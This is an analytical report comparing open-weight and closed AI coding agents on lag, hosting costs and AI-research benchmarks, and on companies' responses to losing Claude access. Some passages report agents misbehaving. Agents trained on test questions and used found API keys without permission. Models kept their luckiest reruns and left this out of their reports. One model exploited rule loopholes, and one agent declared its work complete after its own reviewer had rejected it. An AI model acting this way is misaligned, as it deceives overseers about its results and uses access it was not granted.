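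The two indexes disagree because K3's abilities are uneven. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot's launch comparison included no serious tests of mathematics and none of very long texts, and 24 of its 35 benchmarks covered vision or agents. scaling01 argues that these choices make K3 look better as a general model than it is, but accepts that its coding is comparable to that of American frontier models. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, so it is a poor measure of general intelligence but a fairly good measure of what an engineer would want from a fallback.

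Later estimates also support a lag of a few months. Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months, according to the news page *Open source* on AIAIAI.FYI. Raschka's estimate of three months for K3.1 Pro is within that range. Mozilla reports that the gap on Epoch's index was five points on September 1, below Epoch's average of eight.

The RealCLI results are also consistent with this. V4.1 Flash (September) completed as many tasks as Opus 5 (July), but its joint score was closer to that of Opus 4.8 (May). This implies a lag of about two months if the engineers care only about the finished work, and about four months otherwise.

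None of these figures shows how far open models lag on the hardest tasks. K3 nearly matches Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but is far behind it on version 4.0. Developers may have tuned their models to the older, better-known version. Even without tuning, though, two models of very different ability could both score 88% on an easy test, because almost none of its tasks would separate them. Estimating the lag in months from the version 4.0 gap would require running older closed models on that version.

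GLM-5.3 came within two points of Sol there, about a month after Sol's release. So on hard tasks open-weight models may trail OpenAI's models by much less than they trail Anthropic's. For a lab's ordinary coding in late 2026, a reasonable estimate of the lag is three to five months. For long tasks on unfamiliar code, the lag was probably six to eight months in mid-2026. It has probably shrunk since then, but nobody has repeated CAISI's private porting test with the newer models.

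### What it takes to run one

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. For Kimi K3 at 4 bits, that is 2.8 trillion × 4 / 8, or 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would need 18 of them. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so K3 would need three servers, which would leave about half a terabyte for working memory. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so one server of eight would hold K3 with 0.9 terabytes to spare.

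The working memory mainly holds the context of each running agent, stored so that the model doesn't have to reread it at each step. DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash to keep this small. The main part takes 890 bytes per token, so a full context of a million tokens needs about 0.9 gigabytes. A single server of eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory, and the weights take 0.37 terabytes at 4 bits. The remaining 0.27 terabytes could in principle hold about 300 full contexts, but the server would become too slow long before it was running that many agents.

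A large lab could run these models on a small share of its chips. Ten copies of K3, each on a server with eight B300s, would use 0.8% of a stock of 10,000 chips. A university group with 32 H100s would need 24 of them for one copy of K3, leaving eight for experiments. V4.1 Flash would need only eight. For such a group, losing Claude could slow research more by taking chips away from experiments than by making the code worse.

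Engineers can reduce the load by choosing the harness well. Dan and colleagues found that K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi, an open-source harness, and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with nearly the same success rate. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness they tried. K3 is almost four times as large as GLM-5.3 but uses far fewer tokens per task.

Small models can take over some of the work. A version of the updated V4 Flash compressed to 3 bits per weight runs on a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Uncompressed, the model solves 82.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 7.0% of Terminal-Bench 4.0. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested agents on searching a collection of reports on cyberattacks and explaining which are relevant. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 scored 0.93 out of 1,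 and Opus 5 scored 0.96. A model of that size needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight. It could search documentation and logs while a larger model writes the code.

### Renting an open-weight model

A lab can also pay another company to host the model, which leaves its own chips free. Hosted open-weight models are usually much cheaper than closed ones. AIAIAI.FYI reports that a million output tokens cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $50 from Claude Fable 5. Mozilla describes an open-weight model, probably Kimi K3, that scored two points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30% of its price, or about $15 per million output tokens. The saving is smaller against cheap closed models. On the index's tasks, the updated V4 Flash cost $0.03 per task, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, cost $0.05.

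Hosted models can also be faster. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 215 tokens per second and Claude Opus 4.8 at 66. Being about three times as fast could save engineers enough waiting time to make up for some of GLM-5.2's extra failures, if it did not also write more.

A lab saves money by running its own copy only if it keeps the server busy enough. At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $32 an hour. The same money would buy about 2.1 million output tokens from a host charging $15 per million. To match that, the lab's server would have to generate almost 600 tokens per second around the clock. The threshold is somewhat lower once the host's charges for input are included. A large team running agents overnight might reach it, but a small group working office hours probably would not.

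Renting brings back some dependence on outside companies. Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions in July shows that a popular model can run out of capacity within days. Moonshot's API stayed open during the pause, according to Interconnects, so a lab that connected its agents through it could have kept working.

Once a model's weights are released, a lab can also switch to another host. Fireworks, one such host, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If 100 engineers each had agents solve 100 tasks a day at GLM-5.3's rate of about 3.6 million tokens per task, they would use 36 billion tokens a day, or less than 0.1% of Fireworks' volume. Hosts could easily serve one lab that lost access to Claude. But if Anthropic and OpenAI cut off thousands of customers in the same week, hosts might have to ration service as Moonshot did, and labs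 with their own servers would be better off.

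## Open-weight agents on AI research tasks

Nearly all the results so far measure coding, which is one part of AI research. A lab also has to decide what to study, run and interpret experiments, and make training fast enough to afford. The closed models' lead may differ across these tasks.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, would save money. An agent can write and debug the optimizer, and perhaps write a custom kernel, a small program for the GPU, so that the optimizer doesn't slow training down. It then launches runs with different settings. The results vary a little by chance, so somebody has to decide whether a small improvement is real and whether to test the idea on a larger model.

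Labs already give agents much of their research work. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the vast majority of people Anthropic's Jack Clark meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for everything from debugging training systems to running experiments.

Closed models did badly in two 2026 tests of original research. These results partly support the inference that a lab without Claude and Codex would lose speed in engineering but almost nothing in invention, though engineering and invention are harder to separate than this implies.

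### Speeding up the training of a small model

The best direct comparison of open-weight and closed models is *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by Prime Intellect, a company that develops open-weight models and agent software. It reports 153 runs by 18 models on one research task.

The agent has to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model reads a batch of text and the optimizer adjusts its weights. A well-tuned standard recipe takes 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. The score is the share of that 690-step difference that the agent saves, so a recipe that takes 2,945 steps scores 50%.

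Each agent had a server with eight H200 chips and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than a week. To claim a record, the agent had to run its training recipe eight times and get an average loss slightly below the target. The margin was large enough that a recipe would pass by luck alone about one time in a thousand. The table shows ten of the results.

| Model | Harness | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Steps after 24 hours |
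|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Prime Agent | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | kimi-code | 2,974 | 45.8% | 3,135 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (open-weight) | qwen-code | 3,120 | 24.6% | 3,225 |
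| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Pi | 3,150 | 20.3% | 3,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | Claude Code | 3,205 | 12.3% | 3,205 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 |

A lab that switched from Sol to K3 would probably have lost nothing on this task, and one that switched from Opus 5 would have lost little. A lab that switched from Fable 5 would have lost much more. Fable's best run lasted 8.7 days and K3's lasted 3.6, but Fable was also well ahead after one day. K3 needed between one and 3.6 days to get down to the 3,010 steps that Fable reached in 24 hours. A slower agent also uses more computing power, because each extra day ties up eight expensive chips.

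The results are noisy. Two runs of the same model in the same harness typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the best. The ten-step gap between Opus 5 and K3 is therefore too small to show which is better, and K3's better result in Prime Intellect's own harness could also be due to chance. Fable led K3 by 115 steps after one day, about twice the typical difference between repeats.

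Coding benchmarks would not have predicted this ranking. GLM-5.3 matches Sol on SWE-bench Pro V2 but set no record here, while the older GLM-5.2 closed a fifth of the gap. GPT-5.5 did far better than V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on CAISI's porting test but finished below both here. GLM-5.3 may just have had bad runs or a harness that didn't suit it. Even so, a lab that wants a fallback for long experiments should test the candidates on that kind of work.

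### How the better agents ran their experiments

The models mostly found the same ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models rejected an idea after one run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice that way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments three times and did the full eight runs only when the result looked promising. They also retried ideas that had failed earlier, because a change that did nothing in the old recipe might help in the new one.

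Kimi K3 did some of this well. It tried an optimizer called SOAP, and its first run ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the standard method. K3 built a toy problem that reproduced the fault and found that SOAP was adjusting the weights almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the loss. It fixed this, but the repaired version only reached 3.57, so K3 dropped SOAP. In another run, it deleted two features that had produced its previous record after a newer change made them useless.

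No model came up with a fundamentally new method. Even Fable's winning ingredients resembled published ones. Prime Intellect isn't sure whether this is a real limit of the models or a result of the task, which rewards many small improvements.

Another speedrun, which covered only closed models, suggests that Fable may be somewhat better at coming up with new ideas than its predecessors. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, models had to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best existing solution, so they started from an older one and improved it mostly by shortening the training schedule. Fable introduced new ideas, but it also exploited loopholes in the rules.

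### Turning a base model into an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then post-train it to answer questions, follow instructions and use tools. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can do the post-training. The agent gets a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It has to find or create training data, choose a method, train the model, check the score and try again.

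The human baseline is the official post-trained version of each base model. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, these official versions scored 51.1% on average, and the best agent's models scored 23.2%. The official teams presumably had far more time and computing power. But the agent has an easier goal, because it can tune a model for one test at a time, while an official version has to be good at many things.

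Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the official version of a model instead of training their own. Others found API keys and used them without permission to generate data. A lab that gives a training job like this to any agent, closed or open-weight, needs to restrict what the agent can access.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) includes results for Kimi K3 and several closed models with the four-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B. The table shows the weighted average over seven tests and the scores on three of them, in per cent. BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests writing short Python functions.

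| Agent | Average | BFCL | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.5 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 30.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 29.0 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 30.3 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 27.5 | 46.0 | 64.0 | 46.3 |
| Grok 4.5 in Cursor | 19.9 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 34.5 |
| Official post-trained model | 44.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 70.1 |
| Base model, untrained | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 6.1 |

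K3 did better than its average suggests. It had the highest score of the five agents on four of the seven tests, but its models could not call tools at all and scored zero on BFCL. If K3 had matched Opus 4.8's 47% on that test, it would have beaten Opus overall. An engineer would notice a score of zero and could have the agent fix the problem, so the failure might set a lab back by only an afternoon.

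On average, K3 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released two months earlier, and six points below Sol. Sol had also beaten the official model at tool calling. But K3 finished ahead of Sol on the training speedrun, so the two tests don't show a consistent lead for OpenAI's model in this kind of work.

OpenAI has used Sol for a larger job of the same type. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that OpenAI sells, without human help and from a fairly vague prompt. K3's results with a four-billion-parameter model in ten hours don't show whether K3 could do the larger job.

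### People working with an older model

Both research tests had agents work alone, but a lab's researchers usually work with them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human work. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

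Anthropic released Opus 4.6 four months before Fable 5, which is a typical lag for open-weight models in 2026. METR's pilot is therefore the closest available test of how much such a lag slows down people doing research engineering, although it did not include an open-weight model.

The 1.8 figure may be too high for a typical four-month gap, because Fable 5 was an unusually large improvement. It also applies to a single task with a clear numerical goal, where people can hand nearly everything to the agent. Work that needs more human thought would probably slow down less.

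### METR's time horizons

METR has measured few open-weight models. It added Kimi K2 Thinking to its log of time horizons on November 19, 2025, and had added no newer open-weight model as of the log's last update in May 2026. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-measured only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some had been far from the frontier when they came out.

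| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | November 2025 | 58 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Kimi K2 Thinking and Opus 4.5 came out in the same month, but Opus could handle tasks five times as long (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the Opus figure). K2 Thinking's time horizon at an 80% success rate was only 15 minutes, so an engineer who wanted reliable results would have had to give it very short tasks.

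That fivefold difference probably reflects a real gap in ability, because K2 Thinking and Opus 4.5 were both in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore much harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

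The estimates for newer models are less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval is wide because the model could do most of the tasks METR had. METR has since added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

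If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a lag of three to five months would mean that closed models can do tasks 1.8 to 2.6 times as long as open-weight models can, since 2^(3/3.6) = 1.8 and 2^(5/3.6) = 2.6. The best open-weight model's current horizon, roughly estimated, would then be about 10 to 15 hours, or about six hours if the lag were eight months. Even six hours would be longer than Opus 4.5's horizon a year earlier, so a lab that lost closed tools now would have better agents than almost anyone had in 2025.

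The ratio between models' time horizons is more reliable than the horizons in hours, because an error that doubled every model's horizon would leave the ratio unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

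In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that time horizons like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI and Google have published the length of internal tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The internal work is messier, and its success is harder to check. A 24-hour METR horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent, open-weight or closed, can complete a day of ordinary research. Naam's comparison doesn't include open-weight models, so it doesn't show whether they fall further behind on messy work.

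### Inventing a training method

The evidence that AI is weak at invention comes mainly from a test by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked agents to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

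Scored generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also made training much slower, and the figure dropped to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the extra time and excluded gains that fell outside the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable wrote that it repeated the runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

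Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so the test was no longer a fair measure of invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the human result even when Epoch gave it the paper.

The models had trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that is known to work, much as the weaker models in Prime Intellect's speedrun discarded good ideas because of their own bugs. If an agent implements a researcher's promising idea badly, the lab may wrongly conclude that the idea is no good.

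Owen and Bye report results only for closed models, so their results don't show whether an open-weight model would do worse than Sol's 15%. Fable 5 did so poorly that an open-weight model could hardly do much worse.

### Open-ended research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents even more freedom. The researchers gave them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question, and the papers' original authors graded the agents' work.

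The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred approaches close to their own. But they knew the questions well enough to spot a weak answer that looked convincing.

The agents managed their time badly. According to R&D World, one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours unused.

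A poor harness could explain some of this. Before the experiment, two-thirds of the co-authors surveyed had said the harness might be the cause if a run failed. So the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, and nearly all the same failures appeared. The named models are all closed, and there seems to be no comparable result for an open-weight agent.

### Where the closed lead matters

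A lab cut off from the closed models of mid-2026 would lose little in invention, because those models contributed little. The same seems true of choosing research questions. Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests of judgment, models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

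According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes its own work very differently. It says that Claude can handle the incremental research between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic is describing its own product, and most of these decisions may be small, such as which setting to try next. But if agents do make them, a lab that replaced Claude with a weaker model would get worse decisions as well as worse code.

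An agent makes many of these small decisions when it runs a long series of experiments, and the best closed model had a large lead on this work. Kimi K3 matched Opus 5 and beat Sol at speeding up training, but Fable 5 saved over 200 more steps than K3. It did this by testing ideas more carefully, a skill that falls between engineering and invention. On shorter engineering jobs, such as post-training a small model or writing GPU kernels, K3 was much closer to the best closed models.

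A lab's loss therefore depends on how much work it leaves to agents. If researchers choose each experiment and read each result themselves, K3 could replace most of what Sol or Opus did for them. A lab that lets agents work alone for days on a server full of chips would lose more, because it would spend computing time on badly chosen experiments and sometimes miss an improvement that Fable would have found.

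The closed models released since these tests may have widened that gap. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, though more slowly on some than on others. Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A later round added Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. People still have to finish and check this kind of work, whichever model a lab uses.

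Checking results could take more work with open-weight models, but it is hard to say how much more. The best closed models also exaggerate their results, so a careful lab has to check those too. Relying on a second model to do the checking is not safe. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the automated reviewer it tested cannot be trusted on its own.

Open weights also let a lab train the agent on research tasks, which it can't do with Claude. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates large numbers of post-training tasks and records agents working on them, so that developers can train a model on the recordings. Other groups have raised scores on PostTrainBench by changing only the harness, for example by making the agent plan, prepare data, train and evaluate in separate stages. A lab could use both methods to improve its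 fallback before needing it, though the training would take chips away from its other experiments.

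## What companies did when they lost access to Claude

The tests so far compare models on set tasks. Since 2025, several companies have also lost access to Claude while their engineers were using it for daily work. The engineers' response is evidence of how much the tools are worth to people who know the alternatives. No company seems to have published figures comparing its output before and after the loss, so the evidence comes from an internal email, expense claims, interviews and usage data. None of these companies lost every closed tool at once, so none had to rely on open-weight models alone.

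| Who lost access | When | What they lost | Known replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | June 2025 | Most of its direct supply of Claude 3.x models | Claude from other suppliers, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Claude, except for benchmarking and safety tests | None confirmed |
| Companies under Chinese control | September 2025 | All Claude models | Some staff at Ant and ByteDance kept using Claude |
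| xAI | January 2026 | Claude | Plans for in-house tools; some engineers kept using Claude |
| All customers | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Older Claude models, GPT-5.5 |
| Alibaba's staff | July 2026 | Claude Code, by their employer's order | Qoder |

### Chinese-owned companies after the September 2025 ban

Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude in China. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to companies under Chinese control wherever they operate, including any more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, so these companies must have been spending a lot on Claude.

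Companies that lost access to Claude could have switched quickly. Within hours, Zhipu released a kit for moving from Claude to its GLM-4.5 model and offered 20 million free tokens and much lower prices. The largest companies also had their own models.

Some engineers at companies that lost access kept using Claude. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Ant, the company behind the payment app Alipay, had given employees corporate Claude accounts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did not provide access, but in 2026 it began letting engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* attributes the details about ByteDance to five of the company's employees. Nobody has published how many engineers were involved at either company.

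Other Chinese developers had similar preferences. In January 2026, the writer Afra Wang met a few dozen developers working on AI in Shanghai and around Hangzhou, none of whom used a Chinese coding tool. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) quotes Wang as saying they all used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Google's Antigravity. Wang suspected some confirmation bias, but the result is still striking given that China has several free alternatives.

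The most detailed account from inside a lab comes from Zhang Chi, who spent about a year at ByteDance Seed, the division that trains the company's models, before moving to Peking University. Che interviewed Zhang in April 2026 for the episode *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. Zhang never said how many people at Seed used Claude Code, although the episode's description lists "the ubiquity of Claude Code" as a topic. When Che asked whether everybody in Chinese AI was now using Claude Code, Zhang said no and mentioned being more comfortable with Copilot, another American tool, but agreed that everybody was using American coding agents.

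Zhang found Claude Code and Codex useful enough to take over work from PhD students, but did not find Chinese models useful at all for the same jobs. One of Zhang's colleagues had built a modified version of Claude Code that could run Qwen or DeepSeek, but Zhang expected it to be much less useful with them than with Claude, because the model matters more than the harness. Liu and Han's measurements support this view.

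Zhang's opinion is one person's and is already out of date. The interview took place when the best open-weight models were ones like Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, before DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. DeepSeek's own staff were more positive about V4 soon afterwards.

Zhang mainly attributed ByteDance's gap with American labs to too few chips, poorer data and weaker training infrastructure, and didn't blame a lack of coding tools. ByteDance probably needed half a year for a full round of training, while Google, according to rumour, needed three months. An engineer with a better coding agent still has to wait for chips, so losing Claude would slow a lab like this less than its engineers' enthusiasm for the tool suggests.

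### What continued use shows

An engineer who goes to some trouble to use Claude when the employer's own tool is free must expect Claude to be better. That choice is more convincing than a favourable review because it takes effort, but it gives little indication of how much better Claude is.

Suppose a Claude subscription costs $200 a month and an engineer costs $10,000 a month (both figures are invented). The subscription then pays for itself if Claude makes the engineer 2% more productive than the in-house tool does. ByteDance's expense claims are therefore consistent with Claude having either a large or a small advantage.

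Using Claude carried risks as well as a subscription fee. Anthropic was suspending accounts, which could interrupt work without warning, and engineers who used Claude on company code were sending that code to a competitor. A company that accepts these risks probably expects a gain of well over 2%, but it is hard to be more precise because managers may have tolerated the practice without weighing the risks.

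Habit could explain some of the preference. Engineers who have written scripts and instructions for Claude Code have a reason to stay with it even if another agent is just as good. That would matter less after a few weeks with a new tool, so switching would disrupt a lab that lost Claude only temporarily, whereas a less capable model would hinder its work for as long as the lab relied on it.

Some of Claude's appeal may also come from its harness, Claude Code. If Claude Code is more pleasant to use than the in-house tools, a lab could keep most of that advantage by running an open-weight model inside it or a similar open-source program. Zhang's remarks are evidence against this explanation, but only for the models of early 2026.

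Price also affects which tool engineers use. If ByteDance pays for Claude, its engineers will choose it for even a slight advantage because it is free to them. A flat monthly fee can also buy a heavy user far more work than the same money would at per-token prices. Some of the use may not have been ordinary coding, since Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's outputs.

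### Alibaba's move to Qoder

Alibaba chose to stop using Claude Code. In early July 2026, a person familiar with the order told reporters about the ban (AsiaOne, *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*, 2026). It took effect on July 10. *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company recommended its own coding platform, Qoder, instead. Staff reportedly had to uninstall Anthropic's other products too.

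Before the ban, Alibaba encouraged its staff to use both foreign and domestic AI tools, and its programmers frequently used Claude Code. Chen's source for this is Guo Tao, an AI expert who does not appear to work at Alibaba.

Alibaba cited security as its reason for banning Claude Code and did not claim that Qoder was as good. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor* traces the ban to a June 30 Reddit post whose author had found hidden code for identifying users linked to China. An Anthropic engineer called the code an experiment against account abuse and distillation, and Anthropic removed it the next day. Anthropic had also been suspending Chinese users' accounts since late June, so many of Alibaba's engineers might soon have lost Claude anyway. Alibaba also has a commercial interest in having its engineers use and improve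 Qoder.

The order shows that Alibaba's managers thought the company could manage without Claude Code. Alibaba gave its engineers about a week to switch while it was racing to train better models, which it would hardly have done if it had expected its research to stall. The managers may still have expected a moderate slowdown and judged that leaking research data to a rival would be worse.

There seems to be no public evidence of what happened to engineers' output after July 10, and no confirmed report of exemptions. The closest thing to a complaint comes from an unnamed ChinAI reader who asked acquaintances at Alibaba about the ban and was told that the model in Claude Code was better than what they got in Qoder. The reader also said that Alibaba had given employees access to Claude on an internal platform about a year earlier. That access would not necessarily have ended when Claude Code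 was removed from their computers. If the platform still offers Claude, the ban was less restrictive than it sounds.

Usage figures don't settle how good a replacement Qoder is. Alibaba says Qoder had over five million users in May, and the research firm IDC credits it with 47.6% of the Chinese market for AI coding tools. Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, suspects that IDC surveyed companies, which would mean it counted the tools they provide rather than the ones their engineers use. In a popular post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, a user named Morgan claims that programmers at Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu rarely used their employers' own coding tools.

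Alibaba released Qwen3.8 Max in August, a month after the ban, and its engineers may have had the model earlier. The model had a higher joint score on RealCLI than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so the engineers may have had a better fallback soon after they needed one. The release date doesn't show whether the ban slowed Alibaba's research, because most of the work on the model must have come before July.

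Morgan also predicted that every mainstream Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code by the following Monday. Ding found later in July that they had not. China's National Vulnerability Database warned of a back door in Claude Code on July 8, but told users they could either uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a clean one. Ding takes this as a sign that the authorities knew developers might not want to give the tool up. Even ZCode, Zhipu's coding tool for GLM-5.2, lets users switch to OpenAI's and Google's models in the middle of a project, according to The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door*.

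### xAI after January 2026

xAI, the developer of Grok, relied on Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. In January 2026, xAI's engineers found that Claude no longer worked in Cursor. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* quotes an email in which co-founder Tony Wu told the team, "We will get a hit on productivity". Wu added that the cutoff would push xAI to develop its own coding product and models. According to Storyboard18, Wu understood the cutoff as part of a new policy that Anthropic was applying to all its major competitors.

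Wu's email is the only known statement by a lab's leadership about the harm losing Claude would do. It is fairly good evidence that the harm was real, because Wu was writing to colleagues and had no reason to flatter a rival. But Wu didn't say how large the harm would be, and wrote before anyone had seen the effect.

The email is more surprising because xAI's own Grok 4 had the highest score on Epoch's index in July 2025, six months before the cutoff. Semafor notes that Grok models have historically done worse than their rivals on coding. A lab can evidently lead a broad index and still lose productivity when its engineers have to code with its own model, so a general ranking is not a reliable basis for choosing a fallback.

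The preference for Claude lasted for months. In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff were coding with Claude or other outside tools instead of Grok. Some engineers at SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, had been slow to adopt Grok because they found it less effective. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* cites a report by The Information that xAI's engineers kept using Claude after losing official access. The same report alleges that xAI trained on Claude's outputs, so the engineers may not have kept using Claude only because it was better at coding.

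No source confirms what the rest of the staff used. Cursor also offered OpenAI's models, and an engineer who used those would have lost much less than one who had to use Grok.

Isolating the effect of the cutoff on xAI's research would be nearly impossible. The team responsible for the first stage of training shrank to fewer than five people, and four leaders of Grok's coding work left within months. One employee accidentally deleted training data, which set work back two to three weeks. If losing Claude slowed engineers by 10%, it would have taken 20 to 30 weeks to cause the same delay.

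SpaceX later bought Cursor. In August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor, with November 12 as the proposed date. Those models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, Euronext reports. Anthropic had cut off xAI's engineers in January, but it now planned to expand its service to a product under the same ownership. It is unclear whether xAI's staff got Claude back.

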